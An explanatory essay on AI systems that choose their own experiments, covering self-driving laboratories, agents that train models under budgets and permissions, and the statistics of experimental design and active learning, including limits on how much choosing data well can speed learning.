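# Autonomous data collection as a capability threshold and an oversight problem

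## What it means for an AI system to collect its own data

An AI system collects data autonomously when it chooses its own observations or experiments, carries them out and learns from the results. An experiment here is any action the system takes to gain information, such as asking a person to label a photograph, running a program or mixing chemicals. For most of the history of machine learning, people chose what data to collect. They scraped the web, paid for labels, designed laboratory studies and gave the results to a machine.

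An AI system that picks its own experiments might improve much faster than one that learns from whatever people give it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope named AIs "deliberately seeking out new training data" as one of two ways that AI progress could suddenly accelerate. If such a speed-up were coming, could people tell from the experiments the system picked?

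### Models, data and reward

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In the simplest case, developers assemble a dataset of examples with the right answers attached, called labels. A training program shows the model an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Large language models are first trained to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset.

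What a model learns this way depends heavily on the content of its data. It learns little more from a million near-copies of one example than from the first few.

In reinforcement learning, the training data are the model's own attempts and their outcomes. The model acts in an environment, such as a game or a set of programming problems, a grader scores the result with a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer. But a model that never tries a certain move gets no direct evidence of what that move does, so researchers make these systems explore, or try things partly to find out what happens. The system therefore collects some of its own data, although people usually still build the environment and the grader, and many of the system's actions are aimed at earning reward rather than gathering information.

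### The loop

An AI system that collects its own data repeats a cycle in which it chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result, and updates before choosing again. A project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory that customers operate through software, went through each step. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 try to make a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible in a cell-free mixture, which uses cell machinery, DNA, salts and energy sources to produce protein without living cells.

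GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells, 78 different mixtures to a plate. Software checked that the robots could physically make them. The robots mixed and incubated the recipes, instruments measured the glow, and the laboratory sent back a file of protein yields. GPT-5 then analysed the yields, wrote notebook entries about trends and surprises, and designed the next plates. It had no results at all to go on in the first round, only what its weights already held. After six rounds the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the previous record. (The paper counts 29,527 distinct mixtures; OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the number above 36,000.)

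It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choice of experiments. Ginkgo's staff reformulated some stock solutions after criticism in the notebook entries about the scatter between identical wells, and they bought many of the reagents that GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave the model internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, and Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all of these changes together.

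### Degrees of autonomy

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated laboratories now run day and night on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. But a robot that works through a fixed list of experiments doesn't choose what data it collects. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction between a robotic laboratory, which automates predefined operations, and a self-driving laboratory, where each result changes the next experiment. There are several intermediate arrangements between these two, and they differ in who picks the goal, who picks the experiment and who can stop the work.

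Learning from a fixed dataset is the lowest level of autonomy in data collection. The standard example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that people define the problem for such a predictor, select its training data and set its measure of success. Such a predictor runs no experiments, so its training is the only process to stop.

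At the next level, the learner picks items from a pool. This is the most common form of active learning, which IEEE's *Active learning* groups with reinforcement learning and experimental design as learning by interaction. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a version that Google built to catch unsafe ads. A language model labels many ads as clickbait or harmless, software finds pairs of very similar ads that got opposite labels, and human experts judge those pairs. Engineers fine-tune the model on the experts' judgments and repeat the process. People chose the goal, and they stopped after five or six rounds, when the model's agreement with the experts no longer rose. Fewer than 500 examples trained the smaller of two models about as well as 100,000 had, and the larger one much better. This comparison somewhat overstates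 the benefit of the selection method, because experts labeled the 500 examples while crowd workers labeled the 100,000.

A learner can also invent its own queries, but this can cause problems when a person has to answer them. Ko (2016), in *Active Learning*, describes a network learning to read handwriting that composed its own images for people to label. The images were hybrids of characters and contained no recognisable symbol. Relying on a person limits what the learner can collect, because it gets no data from a query that nobody can or will answer. Invented queries work better when no person has to answer them. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, combined a mutant strain with a growth medium and got its answer from whether the yeast grew. According to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, also titled *Active Learning*, Adam's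 experiments cost a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random and a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment next.

When the experiments are programs, they take so little effort to run that nobody reviews each one. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and returns the results. While using it to work on a benchmark about training methods, models began testing ideas on the side, for instance by simulating a new rule for updating weights on made-up data before trying it in a real training run. One model, Kimi K3, wrote a probing function and used it to run about ninety screening experiments. The model chose these tests itself to pursue the goal set by the benchmark. An operator could end the whole process at any time but had no natural point at which to veto a single simulation.

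Because training runs are more expensive, some experiments limit what agents can spend on them. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each received the same base model, six days and 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), and were told to train the strongest model they could. No person selected the training data or wrote the training code. All ten produced a working assistant. A session ended when the agent declared itself finished, the budget ran out or the deadline arrived. Gemini 3.8 Flash quit after 12 hours, having used 19 of its GPU-hours. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a separate service checks every request against the agent's permissions and remaining money, and a training run already under way stops when the money runs out.

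In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to a laboratory instrument that separates chemical mixtures and identifies their molecules, and asked it to find which of 28 small reactions made the most dye. Researchers approve the objective, the budget and the permitted samples once, and switch the agent on separately. After that it picks each measurement without asking, though they can revoke its permission or hit an emergency stop. It once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from anyone. During the real campaign, a researcher soon told it to measure every sample, which left it to choose only the order and the repeats. To test its choices more fully, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data and let the agent choose freely. It reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement, while a random order would need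 14.5 on average.

In every one of these cases people set the goal, and they mostly set the options too. King notes that Adam could choose among growth experiments and that many self-driving laboratories choose temperatures or concentrations, but people had already decided what could be varied and measured. On King's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, a system that picks experiments within a fixed question is at level 3, and only a level 5 system identifies important problems for itself. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts A-Lab, a self-driving materials laboratory, at the top of a different five-level scale because its loop runs without human supervision, and judges that arrangement an unacceptable risk for shared national facilities. So "full autonomy" can mean that a system chooses its own question or only that nobody supervises it. Autonomy also varies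 by task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), in which the developers describe their own work, reports that AI ran experiments with high autonomy but never got beyond conditional autonomy, where people approve the consequential decisions, when designing learning algorithms.

### Where the learning is kept

GPT-5 improved its recipes over six rounds, but Smith and colleagues describe no retraining. The results went into the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. What a model learns this way lasts only as long as the session or any saved notes. Google's ad classifier, by contrast, updated its weights after every round, so any copy of those weights retains what it learned.

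Agents that record what they learn in notes can lose some of it. The agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) decide over several rounds what data to train a model on. Their scratch files disappear after each round, and once the conversation outgrows the context window, an automatic summary determines what is kept, so the agents also keep a short file of principles. *ATTUNE* (2026), which speeds up model training, keeps a permanent ledger that lets a new session resume the work. Its agents also write down general lessons, but a person must review each lesson before it enters the shared catalogue. A person can't read a change in weights in the same way, because it consists of millions or billions of small numerical adjustments.

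In experiments where AI trains AI, Meng and colleagues distinguish the research agent, which designs the experiments, from the target system, which improves. The target's weights may change substantially while the agent's stay the same. A self-accelerating process would need the improved systems to be better researchers, and Meng and colleagues leave open whether they are.

### What it is not

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with autonomous data collection, partly because each has a borderline case.

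Web scraping gathers existing data, usually by fixed rules. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler, Craw4LLM, that scores links by their likely value for training and visits the highest-scoring ones first. It got over 95% of the attainable performance from 21% of the pages. Craw4LLM does choose its data, but the process becomes the full loop only if what the model learns from one batch of pages changes the scores for the next.

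Synthetic data come from the model itself. A model that writes a thousand arithmetic problems with solutions has observed nothing new about the world. If it runs programs it has written, however, the computer produces output that can differ from what the model predicted. Yang and colleagues therefore class code execution as interaction with an environment.

In self-play, copies of a model compete or converse and learn from the record. They choose most of their moves to win or to keep the conversation going. Self-play becomes more like experimentation when the system sets up particular contests because it expects to learn from them.

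In continual learning, a model keeps training as new data arrive, regardless of who or what chose the data. A model that ranks advertisements and retrains on the clicks is a borderline case of a system collecting its own data. Its ranking determines which ads people see, and therefore which clicks it can learn from, but the ranking is designed to get clicks, and the information is a by-product.

Automated AI research differs from autonomous data collection because it includes writing code and proving theorems, and excludes collecting data in other fields, such as yeast biology. An agent that runs exactly the experiments a person lists is automating research without choosing any data. The two overlap in *AutoTrainess* (2026), where agents training language models switched, midway through a run, to studying the current model's failures and building new training examples to fix them.

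### Throughput, modelling efficiency and exploration quality

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI and its consequences for governance, splits how fast such systems would learn into three factors. Throughput is how many experiments a system completes per unit of time, modelling efficiency is how much general understanding it draws from a given observation, and exploration quality is how informative its chosen experiments are.

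Machine-learning researchers use "sample efficiency" for both modelling efficiency and exploration quality, which causes much confusion. In ordinary machine learning, where someone else supplies the data, a sample-efficient learner forms an accurate general model from few examples. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions produce the data, so the phrase can also mean getting informative observations from few actions. Suppose two chemists each identify the best of Liu's 28 reactions after seven measurements. The first chose the samples well, while the second chose at random but learned enough from the results to predict the remaining ones. Counting measurements would score them equally, although only the first showed skill at choosing what to measure.

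Much of that skill is what researchers call taste, a learned sense of which experiments are likely to be worth running. It includes generating good proposals and telling them from bad ones. In simple settings, a system can calculate an experiment's expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty it would bring. Taste replaces this calculation when nobody can do it. Sourbut argues that taste is mostly specific to a field and comes from experience in it, though some habits, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, carry over to other fields. Reasoning also helps by improving proposals before anyone spends money on them. He thinks it cannot replace the experiments, even for a reasoner far better than any human, unless a good enough simulation exists to run them in. He bases his argument on how human experts develop. When he wrote, he knew of no benchmark that tested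 leading general-purpose AI systems for taste.

The factors can partly substitute for one another. A laboratory that tests 78 mixtures on every plate can make many bad guesses and still find good mixtures, so the GPT-5 result is weaker evidence of taste in choosing experiments than the reported saving suggests. An agent with 1,000 GPU-hours has to choose its experiments more carefully. But each protein reaction in Ginkgo's laboratory incubated for about 20 hours, so better choices could reduce the number of rounds but not make a round shorter than that.

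## How the worth of an experiment is measured

Statisticians have studied how to choose experiments for more than a century, mostly for people who could run only a few. Their methods measure how good exploration is, and some of their results prove limits on how much any chooser, human or machine, can gain from choosing well.

### Where to measure a straight line

The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, asked where to place a limited number of measurements to learn the most from them. Lohr, in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, illustrates the problem with a farmer who must choose which doses of a new fertiliser to try in order to study how crop yield depends on dose. Suppose yield follows a straight line in dose, and call the smallest dose the farmer can apply −1 and the largest +1. Each field's yield is the height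 of the line at the dose it received, plus random noise.

Smith's answer was to give half the fields the smallest dose and half the largest. If you draw a line through two slightly misplaced dots, its slope will be more accurate when the dots are far apart. For any plan that is balanced around the middle dose, the variance of the estimated slope (its average squared error) is

σ² / (N × average of x²)

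where σ² is the variance of the noise in one field, N is the number of fields and x is the dose. With every field at one of the two ends, x² is always 1 and the variance is σ²/N. With doses spread evenly over the range, x² averages one third and the variance is 3σ²/N. So measuring only at the ends gives the same precision with a third as many fields.

A system that picked its doses perfectly would need a third as many fields to learn a slope as one that spread them evenly. That factor is the same for ten thousand fields as for ten million, so the system's advantage wouldn't grow as it collected more data. The reduction depends on what the farmer wants to know. Smith minimised the worst error in the predicted yield at any dose, and by that measure the two-ends plan needs half as many fields as the even spread. For predicting the yield at the middle dose, both plans need the same number.

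Ronald Fisher worked out a more general measure in the 1920s. Write p(y | θ, x) for the probability that experiment x gives result y if the unknown quantity is θ. The Fisher information is the average, over possible results, of

(d log p(y | θ, x) / dθ)²

The Fisher information about a parameter θ is large when a small change in θ would noticeably change which results are likely. Information from independent measurements adds up, and 1 divided by the total is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) can have. In a balanced plan, a field at dose x, measured from the middle dose, contributes x²/σ² to the information about the slope, where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, so a field at the middle dose contributes nothing.

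When there are several unknowns, such as the line's height and slope, the Fisher information is a matrix, and statisticians must reduce it to a single number to rank experiments. The most common method, D-optimality, picks the design with the largest determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible values for all the unknowns together. For the farmer's line, using the two ends gives a determinant three times as large as using an even spread.

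Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in *Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (1960) that a D-optimal design also minimises the worst prediction error, which was Smith's criterion. They also showed how small that error can get: with k unknown coefficients, the worst variance is kσ²/N at best. A line has two coefficients and Smith's plan reaches 2σ²/N, so nobody can beat it. (Smith didn't get much credit at the time. According to Lohr, her paper went largely unnoticed for forty years.)

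Outside simple cases like this one, Fisher information generally depends on the true value of θ, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2023). Suppose a drug's concentration in the blood decays as e^(−θt), where t is time, and a doctor can take one blood sample to estimate the decay rate θ. The best time to take the sample is t = 1/θ, which the doctor can't calculate without already knowing θ.

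### Expected information gain

In 1956 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure that avoids this problem by averaging over everything the experimenter thinks θ might be. This is the expected information gain, which for a finite number of possible results is

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ_y p(y | x) H(θ | y, x)

Here x is the experiment, θ is the unknown, y is a possible result, and p(y | x) is the probability the experimenter gives that result beforehand. The symbol Σ_y means a sum over all possible results. H(θ) is the experimenter's present uncertainty about θ, and H(θ | y, x) is the uncertainty that would remain after seeing y. This uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits and equals H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), where p(θ) is the probability of each possible value of θ. Sixteen equally likely possibilities make 4 bits of uncertainty, because halving sixteen four times leaves one.

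Suppose a box holds 16 components, exactly one of which is faulty. A tester can wire up any group of them and see whether the group works. If the tester wires up eight, either result rules out eight components and reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3, so the test yields 1 bit. Four tests that each halve the remaining candidates always find the fault.

Testing a single component has a 1/16 chance of finding the fault and removing all 4 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise, 15 components could still be faulty, which leaves 3.91 bits, so the tester gains only 0.09. The average gain is about 0.34 bits. Testing the components one at a time takes about 8.4 tests on average and never more than 15, because if 15 components work, the last one must be faulty.

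Unlike the farmer's threefold saving, the tester's saving grows with the number of components. With 1,024 components, halving takes 10 tests and testing one by one takes about 512. But halving only works if the tester can wire components together. If the equipment takes one component at a time, every order of testing in the original example needs 8.4 tests on average, so skill in choosing the order makes no difference. This limit matters for the automated laboratories described earlier, where people had mostly decided in advance what the system could vary and measure. The theory of active learning addresses how often machine learning offers savings like the tester's.

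The farmer's saving looks small when measured in bits. When noise is normally distributed and data are plentiful, gaining one more bit about a slope requires halving the error, which takes four times as many fields. Placing the fields at the ends adds a total of about 0.79 bits (½ log₂ 3), regardless of the study's size.

### The most that one experiment can yield

The expected information gain also equals the uncertainty about the result before the experiment, minus the uncertainty about the result that would remain even if the experimenter knew θ.

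*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why both parts matter with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. "Was this person born in Antarctica?" is a useless question because the answer is almost certainly no. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a very uncertain answer, with 0.89 bits of uncertainty in the paper's illustrative figures, but 0.88 bits would remain even if you knew who the person was, so the answer would tell you almost nothing about their identity. "Is this person European?" splits the candidates almost evenly and has a clear answer for most of them, so it yields 0.80 bits of information.

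This form of the formula also shows that an experiment with k possible results yields at most log₂ k bits on average, however well it is chosen. Uncertainty about the result can't exceed log₂ k bits, and the part subtracted for noise can't be negative. A yes-or-no test therefore yields at most one bit. A tester who already halves the suspects every time can't gain from better choices, and even a superintelligent tester would need at least four yes-or-no tests on average to find one fault among 16.

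There are several ways around the ceiling, none of which involves choosing better. An experimenter can run more tests at once: a plate of 384 wells, each of which either glows or doesn't, could in principle yield 384 bits. A more precise instrument also helps, since one that distinguishes 1,000 levels of brightness raises the limit from 1 bit per well to about 10, if the noise is low enough. Or the experimenter can start with better knowledge. A tester who knows that only two of the 16 components came from a bad batch needs one test. (Luck helps too, but only sometimes. The single-component test yields 4 bits one time in 16, and the ceiling applies to the average.)

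I would therefore be wary of treating exploration quality as something that can improve indefinitely.

For a fixed set of possible experiments, choosing better ones can speed up learning only up to a maximum. Any further speed has to come from higher throughput, better instruments or better use of existing knowledge.

### What the experimenter wants to know it for

Bits measure how much an experimenter learns, but not whether it was worth learning. The value of information is the expected improvement in the experimenter's decisions:

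VOI(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) max_a U(a | y) − max_a U(a)

Here a is an action the experimenter could take, U(a) is its expected payoff on present knowledge, and U(a | y) is its expected payoff after result y. max_a means taking the best available action. If no result could change what the experimenter does, the experiment is worth nothing.

In the earlier example of the box of 16 components, the tester could first test component number one alone or in a group of eight. If the tester wants to find the fault and every further test costs $10, the group test leaves three more tests, for $30. After the single test, the best plan needs 3.69 more tests on average, for about $37. The group test is therefore better, by about $7 on average.

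Suppose the tester only wants to install component number one in a machine. Installing a faulty one would cost $100, and a guaranteed replacement costs $5. With no test, the tester should buy the replacement, because a one-in-16 chance of losing $100 costs $6.25 on average. Testing the component alone cuts the expected cost from $5 to $0.31, so that test is worth $4.69. The group test is worth only $2.50, because the tester can install the component for free if the group works but still has to buy the replacement the half of the time it doesn't. The ranking has reversed, although the group test still yields three times as many bits about where the fault is.

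Part of the trouble is that those bits measure information about the wrong quantity. Rainforth and colleagues note that θ can be almost any quantity of interest. If θ is whether component number one works, the single test yields 0.34 bits and the group test only 0.07. Rainforth and colleagues also mention a similar criticism of a popular score in active learning, which counts information about a model's internal parameters when the model's users care about its predictions. Because the worth of an experiment depends on the goal, an observer may be able to infer something about an agent's goals from the experiments it picks.

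### Planning several experiments ahead

The tester chose each group after seeing the previous result. This is called sequential design, and Herman Chernoff gave it a general theory in 1959. In his procedure, the experimenter finds the hypothesis that best fits the data so far, acts as if it were true, and picks the experiment that would best separate it from the closest alternatives. Chernoff proved that this is close to the best possible procedure when each observation takes so few resources that the experimenter can make a great many.

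Always choosing the most informative next experiment can go badly wrong when only a few can be run. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) built an artificial diagnosis problem with 32 diseases and 24 medical tests, only eight of which work on any given patient. One further test shows which eight work, but it yields zero bits of information about the disease, so a method that looks only one step ahead never favors it.

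They trained a very small language model on this problem twice, rewarding it once for the information from its next test alone and once for the information from its next two tests. The model trained to look two steps ahead learned to begin with the apparently useless test. It was slightly behind after one test, but after five, the evidence it had gathered identified the disease in 75.0% of cases, against 30.2% for the other model. Each result comes from a single training run, on a problem designed to put short-sighted choices at a disadvantage. In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead added less than 0.02 bits per question, while a typical question yielded nearly half a bit.

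Planning several experiments ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of cases multiplies with each step. With 20 available experiments and two possible results each, a planner has 40 cases to consider for one step, 1,600 for two and over 100 million for five. For each case, the planner must recalculate what the experimenter would then believe.

Even one step can take a lot of computing. For a measurement with a continuous range of results, the usual method simulates many results and, for each one, many values of θ. Based on the error rates that Rainforth and colleagues give for this nested method, halving the error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for ordinary simulation.

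One solution is to do the computation in advance. In deep adaptive design, which Rainforth and colleagues review, researchers train a neural network on a huge number of simulated experiments and reward it for the total information gained over each sequence of measurements. During the real experiment, the network uses the results so far to pick the next measurement almost instantly. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) uses this approach because an exact table of the best decisions is infeasible when results are continuous. The network only approximates the best plan, but in the tests that Rainforth and colleagues describe, it chose better experiments than the step-by-step method did.

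A language model's beliefs, however, are not written down as a list of probabilities. Choudhury and colleagues approximate them by having the model name many candidate answers, discarding those that contradict earlier replies, and treating the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions, and software estimates the information gain of each and asks the one with the highest estimate. Across the models and subjects they tried, this raised the success rate at Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to play.

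The method is slow, though. When Kriz and colleagues ran it, a game took about 40 minutes. Their own model, trained beforehand with information gain as its reward, took 39 seconds and usually did better. They calculated the reward with a fixed list of animals and used GPT-5 to judge how likely each answer was. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also trains a model to choose questions, but according to Kriz and colleagues, it estimates the information from the model's own predictions. This is a weakness if those predictions are poor to begin with.

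It isn't clear whether training of this kind teaches a general skill. Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a disease-guessing game, then had it question simulated patients from other medical specialties. Correct diagnoses rose from 84.8% to 90.2%, but the test had only 92 cases and the margins of error overlap. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found no transfer to tasks left out of training when a language model learned from a program that always asked the most informative question.

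### When the model is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the experimenter has the right kind of model. If crop yield rises to a peak at the middle dose and then falls by the same amount, a farmer who measures only at the lowest and highest doses will find equal yields, fit a flat line and conclude that fertiliser makes no difference. Measuring more fields at those two doses will make the estimate of the slope more precise but won't reveal the mistake.

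In 1918, Smith warned that her best designs give no evidence about whether the assumed type of curve is correct, and that they suit only an experimenter who already knows it. Adding one more dose doesn't solve the problem, because a more complicated curve can still go undetected. Her best design for a simple curve puts a third of the fields at each of −1, 0 and +1. Since x³ − x is zero at all three doses, adding it to the curve wouldn't change the values there, and the experiment couldn't detect it.

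As a compromise, Smith proposed spreading measurements over the whole range, with extra clusters at the ends. If the farmer moves a tenth of the fields to the middle dose, the peak becomes visible, and estimating the slope with the same precision takes only about 11% more fields. Splitting the fields equally between the ends and an even spread takes 50% more, for a total that is still half of what an even spread alone would need.

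An automated system that maximises expected information gain won't take this precaution unless someone builds it in. Rainforth and colleagues point out that, for a straight-line model, the most informative measurement is always at the extremes, whatever the experimenter believed at the start. The formula includes uncertainty about the line's height and slope, but not about whether the relationship is a straight line. They warn that adaptive methods can get stuck repeating similar measurements. This is worse than fitting a wrong model to data that someone else collected, because the wrong model also determines which data are collected.

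Kriz and colleagues produced a similar failure in a language model that was learning to guess animals by asking questions. They calculated its reward from a list of 100 mammals, though it would later have to guess animals of all kinds. "Is it a mammal?" is a good opening question, but it earned almost no reward in training because the answer was always yes. The model later solved 16.7% of games, while one trained on 100 varied animals solved 41.3%, and the mammal-trained model did worse even when the answer was a mammal.

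Several recent methods try to make designs safer. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) plans for the worst case and lets the experimenter draw designs at random from a chosen distribution instead of committing to one. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are narrower problems than a missing curve. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) argues that measurements should also resemble the cases where people will use the model, and should not magnify the model's errors. The farmer's two-ends plan reveals a lot about the slope but covers very few of the doses that farmers would use.

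## How much a learner gains by choosing its data

The farmer saved a fixed factor of three by choosing doses well, but the tester's saving from choosing groups of components well grew with the number of components in the box. Theorists of active learning work out which kind of saving to expect when a machine learns to sort examples into classes. They compare an active learner, which chooses examples to have labelled from a large unlabelled stock, with a passive learner, which gets labels for random examples. Each learner produces a classifier, a rule that assigns every example to a class, and the theorists count the labels each learner needs before its classifier's error rate is low enough.

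### Finding a cut-off

Suppose engineers want to know the load at which a type of cable snaps. Loads run from 0 to 1, and the cable survives every load below some cut-off and breaks at every load above it. An active learner tests 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, halving the remaining range each time. Ten tests locate the cut-off within a range 1/1,024 wide.

A passive learner tests loads at random. After n tests, the closest loads above and below the cut-off are about 2/n apart on average, so locating the cut-off to within a thousandth takes about 2,000 tests. To locate it to within a millionth, the active learner needs only ten more tests, while the passive learner needs about two million in total. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) starts from this kind of exponential saving and asks how common it is.

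Almost all of the saving comes from reacting to results. If the engineers had to order every test in advance, the best list would be about 1,000 evenly spaced loads. With two batches, they would need only 62 tests. The first 31, evenly spaced, would cut the range to a 32nd, and 31 more within that piece would cut it to a 1,024th. A laboratory that runs its experiments in a few big rounds, as Ginkgo's did, can finish faster and keep much of the advantage, but it needs more experiments than if it chose them one at a time.

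The learner can also work from random examples instead of choosing each load itself. In 1994, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a method in which the learner looks at random examples one at a time and requests a label only if the classifiers that fit all the earlier labels would label the new example differently from one another. For the cable, this means testing a random load only if it falls in the range where the cut-off could still be. Of the first 2,000 random loads, the learner would test about 15 and infer the results for the rest.

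### Finding a narrow band

Now suppose a machine shakes dangerously only within a narrow band of speeds, and engineers want to find it. If the band is 0.001 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, the best plan is to test speeds 0.001 apart, which takes up to 1,000 tests and about 500 on average. Testing speeds at random takes 1,000 on average. Choosing the speeds saves only about half the tests, because a test outside the band shows only that the band isn't there. In general, finding a band of width w takes on the order of 1/w tests, however well the learner chooses them.

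Once a test lands inside the band, halving works again. Finding a band 0.1 wide takes at most ten tests, and locating both edges to within 0.001 takes another 14. When the band is much narrower, most of the tests go to finding it.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the star number. It is the largest number of examples for which some classifier has, for each example, an alternative that differs from it on that example alone. A large star number means many labels are needed, because each label rules out only one alternative. Cut-offs have a star number of 2. Bands have no upper limit, because a thin enough band can cover any one speed on a list and miss the others. If every band must be at least w wide, the star number is about 2/w.

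When all labels are correct and the star number is finite, the number of labels an active learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the precision, as it did for the cable. Active learning needs about as many labels as passive learning in the worst case if the star number is infinite. Most of the classifiers that interest theorists have infinite star numbers, even those that divide examples with a straight line in two dimensions.

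These worst cases include the labels a learner needs to confirm its answer. If the machine has no dangerous band, a learner that starts by assuming so is right before its first test, but it still needs about 1,000 tests to rule out a band 0.001 wide. Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan showed in 2010 that if you count only the labels needed to find a good classifier, and the classifiers aren't infinitely flexible, then for any passive method there is an active one that eventually needs fewer labels as the required precision rises. So choosing data well can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find a good answer without reducing the number needed to confirm it. Anyone who has to approve the result may still need the larger number.

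### What makes a problem easy

Hanneke introduced the most widely used measure of difficulty, the disagreement coefficient, in 2007. Let h* be the best classifier available, and gather every classifier that disagrees with h* on at most a fraction r of all examples. Write D(r) for the fraction of examples on which at least one of these near-equals disagrees with h*. The disagreement coefficient is

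θ = the largest value of D(r) / r, over all r > 0

For the cable, the near-equals are the cut-offs within a distance r of the true one. They disagree with it only within r on either side, so D(r) = 2r and θ = 2. For the band of width 0.001, when r is just above 0.001, the near-equals include very thin bands at every other speed. Each differs from h* only on the true band and on its own thin stretch, but together these differences cover every speed, so D(r) is 1 and θ is about 1,000.

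A problem is easy when all the classifiers that are nearly as good as the best one differ from it in the same small region. As Langford and Schapire (2015) explain in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, the learner can then focus increasingly on that region. If these classifiers each err in a different place, the problem is hard because no single region is worth concentrating on. When the labels are correct, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's method needs a number of labels roughly proportional to θ times the logarithm of the precision.

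The coefficient depends on the data as well as the classifier. Flat boundaries have an infinite star number, but if the examples are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ grows only with the square root of d, according to *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023). *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) shows that large savings are also possible for decision trees, which classify examples through a series of simple tests, but only under assumptions about the trees and the data. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple classifiers with well-behaved noise.

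Large neural networks are far from simple. If a network is flexible enough to change its answer on any one example while keeping nearly all its other answers, then for every example there is a nearly equally accurate network that gets it wrong, as with the thin bands. The theory guarantees little for such a network, so whether choosing data helps has to be tested by experiment.

### What noise does

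Real labels contain mistakes, and some examples are ambiguous. Let v be the error rate of the best classifier available and e the tolerance, meaning how much worse than that the learner's own classifier may be. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how flexible the classifiers are, Hanneke and Yang give these bounds for v larger than e:

- A passive learner needs about v/e² labels.
- An active learner needs at least about v²/e² labels in the worst case.

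With v = 0.1 and e = 0.001, the passive learner needs about 100,000 labels and the active learner at least 10,000. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 multiplies both numbers by 100, so the saving is still at most tenfold. In the worst case, choosing the data can't reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of about 1/v, which is about three if even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time.

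To see where this limit comes from, suppose that a fifth of the examples are so ambiguous that their labels are nearly coin flips, and that the learner has already mastered the rest. Even the best classifier is wrong about half the time on the ambiguous fifth, so v is about 0.1. The learner needs many labels to find out which way the ambiguous ones lean, just as it takes many tosses to find out which side a slightly bent coin favours. An active learner can take all its labels from the ambiguous fifth, while a passive learner gets only one in five of its labels there, so the active learner needs a fifth as many. But it can't make each label more informative, so the number it needs still grows with 1/e².

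Mistakes that occur evenly at random do much less damage. Suppose the sensor on the cable rig gives the wrong result in 10% of tests. At each step of the halving, the learner can test seven almost identical loads and use the majority result. The whole search then takes 70 tests and succeeds about 97% of the time. The best classifier disagrees with a tenth of the labels here too, so v is again 0.1, but the saving is far more than tenfold. The 1/v limit applies when the noise is in the worst possible place, among examples the learner can't classify from clearer ones nearby.

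Many real problems probably lie between these extremes, with labels that become more ambiguous near a boundary. Hanneke and Yang proved that when points with almost evenly split labels are rare enough, active learning always needs fewer labels, and the saving grows as more precision is required. In an intermediate case, the saving is a factor of about 1/√e, or roughly thirtyfold at e = 0.001, again ignoring constants.

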